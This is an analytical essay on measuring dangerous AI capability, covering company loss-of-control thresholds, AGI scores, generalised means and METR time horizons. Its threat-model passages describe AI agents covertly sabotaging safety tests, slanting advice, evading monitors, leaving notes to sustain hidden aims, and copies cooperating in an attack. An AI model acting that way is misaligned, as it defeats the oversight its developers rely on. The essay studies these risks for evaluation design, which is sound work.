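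GPT-6 Astra is easier to classify by the threat it poses than by how general it is. It meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which resembles the definition of cyberwarfare AI, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI.

The names are a good start, but most of the definitions need work before anyone could test whether a system meets them. For instance, nobody can observe a system operating "indefinitely". Also, an AI that survives for a year on a forgotten server because nobody is looking for it has shown much less capability than one that survives for a week while a government tries to shut it down.

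### Thresholds for misalignment and loss of control

Company safety policies use the same method. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then defines each critical level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm.

These are the main provisions in late 2026:

| Policy | Misalignment or loss of control | What changed |
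|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Replaced exploratory levels that had no rule for accepting risk |
| OpenAI, May 2026, Tier 2 | Has about the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades detection by various kinds of evaluation | Added to meet legal requirements; still exploratory |
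| OpenAI, May 2026, Tier 3 | Better than top experts at most complex projects, and so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control | As above |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | An argument about whether models could act covertly, whether they would, and whether safeguards would stop them | Succeeded a requirement triggered by an AI research threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Lists loss of control as a risk to assess, and leaves companies to define the tiers | Companies have begun publishing tiers |

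#### Google

Google's level concerns *instrumental reasoning*, meaning reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Google defines situational awareness as a model's ability to find and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth as its ability to get around basic oversight.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Version 3.1, from April 2026, turned the idea into a "tracked" level, a new category for harm that is significant but less than severe. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from its own use of the model. Google may accept the risk without further safeguards if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is a sensible way to treat a necessary condition, because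 Google investigates a model that reaches the level rather than assuming it is dangerous.

The next step up is more questionable. Google links severe misalignment risk to its critical levels for AI research, so a model could be very good at hacking and concealment without reaching them if it was mediocre at research. It might reach Google's critical level for cyberattacks, but that level is about people misusing the model, and it requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access. The Hugging Face attack began in a company's internal test, and in a similar case at Google, the tracked level might be the only one that applied to the danger from the model itself.

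#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, none of which is evading human control. A critique published soon afterwards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Hacking skill is a reasonable warning sign, because a model that is good at hacking may be able to break out of a test environment. But an agent that weakens safety tests already has access to them, so it doesn't need to hack anything.

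The loss-of-control tiers come from a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian law and the EU Code. They describe concealment directly, which is an improvement, but they combine it with general skill. A Tier 3 model must both outperform top experts at most complex projects and be extremely stealthy. If a model had Tier 3 stealth but Tier 1 project skills, its tier would be unclear from the descriptions, even though stealth would matter far more than project skills for sabotaging safety tests.

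#### Anthropic

Anthropic used to require a written case about the risks of misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Later that month, it rewrote its policy and committed to publishing reports on the risks of all its models every three to six months.

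Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a threat model and argues for a series of claims about it. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Others are that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed. The argument depends on propensity and opportunity as well as capability. The drawback is that an outsider has to assess a chain of judgements to find out whether anything has changed since the last report.

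OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, regardless of which thresholds the model has met, and the company is still writing the rules.

### What the threat-first approach gets right

People can find and fix mistakes in a level defined by what a particular threat requires. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". "Exceptional AGI" can't be corrected this way because it isn't defined by any particular threat.

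With this approach, developers also know which capabilities to test when making an "inability" case. If a threat requires stealth, the developer can try to show that a model lacks it, even if the model is very good at mathematics.

### Definitions that restate the outcome

A level defined by what a threat requires can be as circular as "transformative AI" if the definition describes the outcome instead of the abilities needed to cause it. For example, a policy that defined a level as "able to cause a catastrophe" would not help someone test a new model.

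Google's tracked level has a mild form of this problem. It usefully names two abilities, but it defines the required amount of each by the outcome, as enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. To apply the threshold, an evaluator must already know how much stealth that would take, which is what a threshold is supposed to specify.

"Can't rule out" also makes the level depend partly on the evaluator's knowledge. A company with poor tests could rule out very little, so its models would reach the level early. This is cautious, but two companies could classify identical models differently.

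Carlsmith mostly avoids circularity by keeping the capability and the catastrophe in separate premises. Some circularity remains in his phrase "grant significant power", because which tasks grant power depends on the state of the world. Hacking would grant much less power if defenders had already fixed most of the flaws in important software.

### Routes that nobody listed

A list of threats can cover only threats its writers thought of. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, published two months before the Hugging Face attack, describe what "the model" can do and don't mention copies working together. But the agents in that attack got further together than any of them could have alone.

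Anthropic's August report at least makes the assumption explicit by defending the claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This claim is especially hard to support, because if nobody has thought of a route to harm, a reviewer won't notice that it is missing.

Google uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need reassessment, and then assesses the danger with tests built around specific threats. A large rise in a general score is also a good reason to check whether the list of threats is still complete, although it doesn't show what the model could do.

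### Comparing companies

A model might get past a simple automated monitor in 30% of trials but never get past a stronger one. Google might decide that this model has reached the tracked level, which concerns *basic* oversight. OpenAI would probably place it below Tier 2, which requires *reliable* evasion of various methods. Anthropic might conclude that the model's covert capabilities aren't *strong*. All three could be applying their own policies correctly.

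The companies also don't share a definition of the harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, but it says its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. So if one company's model has passed a threshold and another's has not, it doesn't follow that the first model is more dangerous.

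Outside scrutiny could make the policies easier to compare, but so far it has been limited. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but finds it still relies on the company's internal judgement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report.

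Even when a threat is described precisely, a company can be unsure whether its model has reached the corresponding capability level. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

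### Making a vague threshold observable

Google's tracked level could be the starting point for a more definite threshold:

> Testers give the model 60 staged assignments, with the harness and permissions it has in normal internal use and a budget of $500 for each. They instruct it to complete a harmless but forbidden task during each assignment without anyone noticing. The model reaches the level if it completes a forbidden task at least once without the company's current monitor or a trained reviewer flagging it.

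Telling the model to try makes this a test of ability instead of propensity. The number of assignments gives "can't rule out" a definite meaning. If the model's true success rate were 5% or more, and the trials were independent, the chance of it failing all 60 would be less than 5% (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Sixty failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 assignments.

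The rule is cautious, since a model with a true success rate of only 1% would still reach the level about 45% of the time. Whether that is too strict depends on the threat, because even a 1% success rate may be too high if one unnoticed success could do lasting damage.

A better monitor could put the same model back below the level. This makes sense when the level marks a prerequisite for a threat rather than a general grade of ability, because the threat depends on getting past the monitor that the company uses. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the monitor, the harness or the model's permissions.

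The new wording is also narrower than Google's. It covers one model working on one assignment at a time, so cooperating copies would need their own trials. The harmless task might be easier or harder to hide than real sabotage, and a model that deliberately failed would look safer than it was. But two evaluators who watched the same 60 trials should still agree on whether the model had reached the level.

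## Why can a single score for general ability mislead about danger?

Two models with the same *aggregate score*, a single number that combines results from many tests or abilities, can have very different abilities, and a threat may depend on only a few of them. Still, it would be simpler to give each model one such score and worry more about models with higher scores than to test for each threat separately. A test like the 60 staged assignments covers only one threat, so a developer with fifty threats to consider might need fifty tests.

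### How the AGI score is built

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an "AGI score" to go with their definition of AGI, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. The score builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of research into which test results tend to go together. It has ten abilities, each worth 10%:

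| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
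| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now history. Nobody appears to have published comparable ones for the leading systems of late 2026.

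Each ability is divided into parts, and the weight of each part has little to do with danger. Recognising speech is worth four points out of 100, while planning is worth one and understanding what other people know and believe is worth two. The research agent that weakens safety tests would rely heavily on planning and on predicting its reviewers, which together are worth three points. GPT-5 scored all three of those points in 2025. Most of the 43 points it lacked were for memory, speed and vision.

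The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the models that have since proved decades-old conjectures can't score higher. A ceiling is reasonable for a measure of human-level ability, but some threats depend on skills far beyond those of an educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading" because a sum can hide a critical weakness. A system that scored 0% for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, but it could still score 90% overall. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

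The choice of categories matters as much as the weights. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten categories, but only one is called memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged their three memory abilities into one and weighted the eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% instead of 57%.

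### Averages that penalise weakness

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is, because a person or a machine with one very weak faculty often can't make full use of the others. He replaces the average with a *generalised mean*, in which a number *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. For *n* abilities with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>:

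> M<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at *p* = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean.

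GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes a difficulty, because multiplying by zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, or floor, of one in a million. The result depends heavily on this choice, as a calculation from the published scores shows:

| Floor, as a fraction of full marks | GPT-4's geometric mean | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
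| Zero | 0% | 0% |
| One in a million | 0.2% | 15% |
| One in a thousand | 4% | 31% |
| One in a hundred | 9% | 39% |

Fourati's own figure for GPT-5 is 16%, because he starts from a total of 58% instead of 57%. He suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. But a test with a hundred questions can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, or from one in a thousand. The same answers from the models make GPT-5 about 66 times as general as GPT-4 with the smallest positive floor in the table, and about four times as general with the largest.

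Fourati's preferred measure averages the generalised mean over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He supports it by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests can't be compared directly. The measure also depends on the floor. With a floor of one in a hundred, GPT-5's 24% becomes about 36%.

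His measure does show where a gain would most improve a system's balance. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% of full marks, as he does for an imaginary successor, adds only three points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems have taken tests of four abilities, each marked out of 100:

| | Finding software flaws | Writing code to exploit them | Planning an attack | Understanding speech | Average | Geometric mean |
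|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A particular cyberattack requires a score of at least 80 on each of the first three abilities and doesn't require understanding speech. Only System A can carry it out. The two systems have the same ordinary average, but the system that can't carry out the attack has the higher geometric mean. It also scores higher on every other generalised mean with *p* below 1, and therefore on Fourati's combined measure.

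Fourati is measuring generality, and System B is the more balanced system. He also says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. It would be a mistake to use his measure, or any other that rewards balance, to rank systems by danger.

Balance between abilities does matter for some threats. An AI that had to keep itself running for years without human help would need to earn money, repair its software, avoid detection and deal with surprises, and a serious weakness in any of these could stop it. Its lowest score is therefore informative, unlike in the cyberattack, where the lowest score is for an ability that the attacker never uses.

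Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the attack requires a minimum for each ability and no average can represent that. Dropping speech and averaging the other three abilities would correctly rank System A above System B. But a system with scores of 100, 100 and 60 would average 87 and fail to carry out the attack, while one that scored 80 on all three would succeed with a lower average.

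*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale that does use minimums. Each system gets a separate score for each family of abilities and reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. With a threshold of 60 in all four families, System B would pass and System A would fail, so such a general level can be as misleading as the geometric mean. An analyst could fix this by setting the thresholds for the cyberattack at 80, 80, 80 and 0.

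Chojecki's scale would also need to combine test results differently. Within each family, he uses the system's worst result across several sets of tests. This is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a system, but an attacker can choose the method that the system is best at, so an analyst judging danger would often want the best result.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues more generally that "general" has no meaning until someone specifies a mix of tasks and the resources available. This follows almost directly from his definition of generality as a system's expected performance on that mix with those resources, but the example of the two systems supports it.

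One of Majumdar's measures is the highest score that a system reaches on all but a permitted share of tasks. System B scores higher, by 70 to 10, if the permitted share is zero, but System A scores higher, by 90 to 70, if it is a quarter. The second ranking is right for this cyberattack only because System A's weakness is in speech. If its weakness were in finding software flaws, System A would still score higher but would be unable to carry out the attack.

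### What abilities have in common

System A might be unusual. If real systems that are good at one thing are generally good at everything, a single score could predict danger fairly well.

Something like this is true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers summarise the pattern with a common factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in all the results as possible, typically 40–60%.

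In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Scores were positively correlated for every pair of tests with enough data, and the average correlation was 0.82. Among the 19 models with complete results on five tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores.

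This is partly because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still explained 77%. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which put the figure at 66%. These results are substantial evidence that models have a general ability, or at least that developers tend to improve many abilities at once.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On a set of four tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when models designed to reason at length appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. When he instead added models to a single growing sample, the factor still explained over 90% of the variation.

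Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the common factor and examining the remaining correlations. Models that were better than expected at school arithmetic tended to be worse than expected at graduate-level science. All five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, and removing such a factor forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 whether or not models specialise. The observed average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of specialisation. Evidence would have to come from particular pairs of tests, and 19 models is a small sample for that.

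Even a strong correlation between general ability and a dangerous skill is more useful for flagging a possible danger than for ruling one out. Suppose that models' scores on a hacking test correlate at 0.82 with their general scores, and that the hacking scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. One model's general score predicts a hacking score of 70, while an attack requires 80. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the model has about a 19% chance of scoring at least 80. A developer could reasonably use the general score to decide which models to test first, but not to skip the hacking test for this model.

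The correlation may also be weaker for dangerous skills. None of Krakauer's five core tests covers hacking, deception or the design of viruses. Developers can also deliberately weaken the correlation, for example by removing virology papers from a model's training data. If the removal worked, the model's general score would overstate its skill with viruses. If a company trained a model specifically to find software flaws, the general score would understate its skill at finding them.

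The Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure that METR adapted to estimate Anthropic's pace, relies on this tendency of abilities to rise together. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.00 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.48. The index is useful for following progress over several years, because an individual test stops distinguishing between models once most models get nearly everything right. It is less useful for comparing models that are close together. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71, with a range of uncertainty that overlaps almost entirely with Claude Fable 5's, and even a precise score wouldn't show which of the two was better at hacking.

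### Theorems and freelance projects

The most recent results suggest that a strong common factor can coexist with a very jagged profile.

According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as the work professionals were paid for. Many people earn their living from projects like these, far more than the very few who could solve the mathematics problems.

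The two results average 59%. A model that scored 59% on both tests would have the same average as GPT-6 Astra, but it would be much worse at mathematics and nearly three times as successful at freelance work. GPT-6 Astra would be more worrying if a threat required original mathematics, perhaps to break a method of encryption, but the other model might be more worrying if the threat required many kinds of ordinary office work.

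A capability profile can also change quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of its freelance projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. A safety argument that relied on AI being bad at freelance work would have needed frequent revision.

Combining the achievements of different systems can easily exaggerate how uneven a system's abilities are. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. Comparing that proof with Astra's 21% would wrongly treat the two results as one model's. The FrontierMath comparison avoids this problem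 because both of its results come from the same model.

Leading models also have odd weaknesses on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every attempt at each question and at closely related versions of it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

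Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in testing, and they favoured failures that people would find shocking, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the failures show that a model can be unreliable at simple tasks in the same year that AI helps make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem.

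A model that miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture might still find a flaw in a bank's software, because an attack on software may never require it to look at a picture. But a person who couldn't count mugs would be unlikely to find such a flaw, so someone who saw the model fail might wrongly dismiss the risk.

### Tools that fill the gaps

A system's weakness in one ability protects people only if the system can't get around it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several workarounds that developers already use for their models' weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store long-term memories can reread a whole collection of documents each time it starts work, and one that invents facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability. For example, rereading everything takes a lot of computation,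 and they expect it to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

People measuring progress towards AGI can reasonably discount a workaround, because they want to know whether the model has the underlying ability. But in a threat model, a workaround that works for long enough matters as much as the ability would. An agent that pursued a hidden aim by leaving notes for its next session could do as much damage as one that remembered the aim.

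A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model. AGI Society reports two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. An analyst who had seen only the first result might have treated poor exploration of new environments as a safeguard, although one change to the harness would remove it.

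Tools also affect which of two systems is closer to being dangerous. Suppose the cyberattack did require understanding speech, so that an attacker needed at least 80 on all four abilities. Neither system could carry it out. But System A would need only a good speech-recognition program, which anyone can install, while System B would have to improve at everything. System B would still have the higher geometric mean.

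A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks an ability should therefore test the model with the best available substitute for that ability. Substitutes can include people and other models as well as tools. For example, a human accomplice or another model could listen to the calls on System A's behalf.

Some substitutes for a missing ability make a system easier to catch. An agent that stores its plans in files leaves something for a monitor to read, and an accomplice might report the agent. GPT-5's 0% for memory storage could therefore have made a hidden aim easier for a developer to detect, even if it didn't prevent the model from pursuing one. That depends on whether anyone reads the files, which no score for the model measures.

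## How much does the length of task an AI can complete tell us?

Ranking AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete is appealing partly because everyone has some sense of what a person can get done in a day, while few people know what to make of 162 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, imagines giving human experts a time limit *t* for each task and the AI no limit at all. The system is a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most of those experts on most cognitive tasks.

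| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question, recognise an object in a picture |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, write a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper, develop an app |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery |
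| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo stops at a year because people can almost always split a longer project into parts that don't require anyone to keep the whole project in mind. To describe more powerful systems, he adds a second variable, the number of people the AI is compared with. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

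He gives several reasons to expect long tasks to be especially hard for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can't gather as much data.

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that the kind of task matters as well as its length. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the design would be beyond language models without algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo replied that it would be much longer before AI could match the summary an expert could write in a month. He predicted only that AI would master tasks of the same length closer together in time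 than people might otherwise expect.

Like the Levels of AGI, Ngo's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks" without specifying them, so anyone measuring *t* must first choose the tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose a set, made up mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it uses them:

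1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It puts the AI in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI cheated.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
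4. It finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the AI's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

> p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)<sup>b</sup>]

where *p* is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The pace has increased. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), reported a doubling time of about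 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

### What the newer tasks changed

The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks. METR needed one because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* explains, and the best models had begun to solve nearly all of them.

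The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, shows how uncertain the results had become. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable.

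Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The new set also includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure doesn't reflect this kind of weakness, because it applies to tasks with checkable answers.

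The trend in horizons is more certain than any particular horizon. METR treats its human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

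Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

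### Half the time is not most of the time

Most capability levels don't specify how often a system must succeed, whereas a time horizon always comes with a success rate. The usual rate of 50% is too low for many purposes, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher rates.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each hour. The 50% horizon *T* then works like a half-life:

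> p(t) = 0.5<sup>t/T</sup>

An AI with a 27-hour horizon would complete half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of all 54-hour tasks. It would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 8.7 hours, and a 99% chance of completing one of about 23 minutes.

Measurements suggest that the real drop can be steeper. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (the latter quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The table compares the half-life model with METR's type of curve for an AI with a 27-hour horizon, assuming that its success falls off as GPT-5's does.

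| Chance of success | Task length, half-life model | Task length, curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

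One probable reason for the steeper drop is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended heavily on the task, and not only on a random chance of error in each hour of work.

This matters for any threat model that relies on repeated attempts. An attacker whose AI succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks can't assume that a second attempt will work if the first one fails. The AI might always fail at the particular task the attack requires, in which case more attempts would achieve nothing, or it might always complete that task, which would make the attack far more dependable than a 50% success rate.

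The shape of the curve matters even more for arguments that a system is safe because it can't do something. Suppose a threat requires a single task that would take a skilled person 200 hours, and the best AI has a 27-hour horizon. Its chance of success is about 0.6% under the half-life model but about 16% on the curve shaped like GPT-5's. A developer might accept a 0.6% risk but not a 16% one. Even if the 0.6% figure were right, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 200 hours in about ten months.

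### Does a long plot need a long horizon?

Many threat models for misaligned AI involve a plan that takes days or weeks. The system has to remember what it has done, notice when something has gone wrong and adapt when people change their defences. In 2023, Ngo predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". A test made up of short questions gives little evidence about this ability, so a time horizon adds information that most benchmark scores leave out.

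But a plot that lasts a month doesn't necessarily require an AI with a one-month time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

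An AI that slants its advice towards lax safety testing every day for a month is repeating a few-minute task about 30 times. A research agent that secretly weakens 20 safety tests might be doing 20 separate tasks of an hour or two each. But if reviewers compare the tests, the agent has to keep its changes consistent, which makes the job one longer task. Working through a company's network is an even longer task if what the intruder can try next depends on each machine it reaches.

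An analyst should therefore look for the longest part of the plan that the AI can't split up, and estimate how long it would take a skilled person. This part may shrink if the AI can leave itself good notes or share information with other agents, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

METR's tasks also lack an opponent. An agent can make an obvious mistake, correct it an hour later and still get full marks. If an AI were carrying out a secret plan, the same mistake could alert a monitor and end the attempt. A 27-hour horizon is therefore not evidence that an AI could spend even one hour on sabotage without anyone noticing. Showing that would take a test like the 60 staged assignments with forbidden tasks.

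### Whose hours, and at which tasks?

The hours in a 27-hour horizon are human working time, not the time an AI spends working on its own. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A team that checked on an agent only at the end of each day might find that it had finished several days' worth of human work.

The people whom METR times are also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who may need much longer than someone who already knows the project. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

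The biggest limitation is that an AI's horizon depends on which tasks are chosen. When METR studied other domains, such as self-driving and computer use, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a horizon of 27 hours in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another domain.

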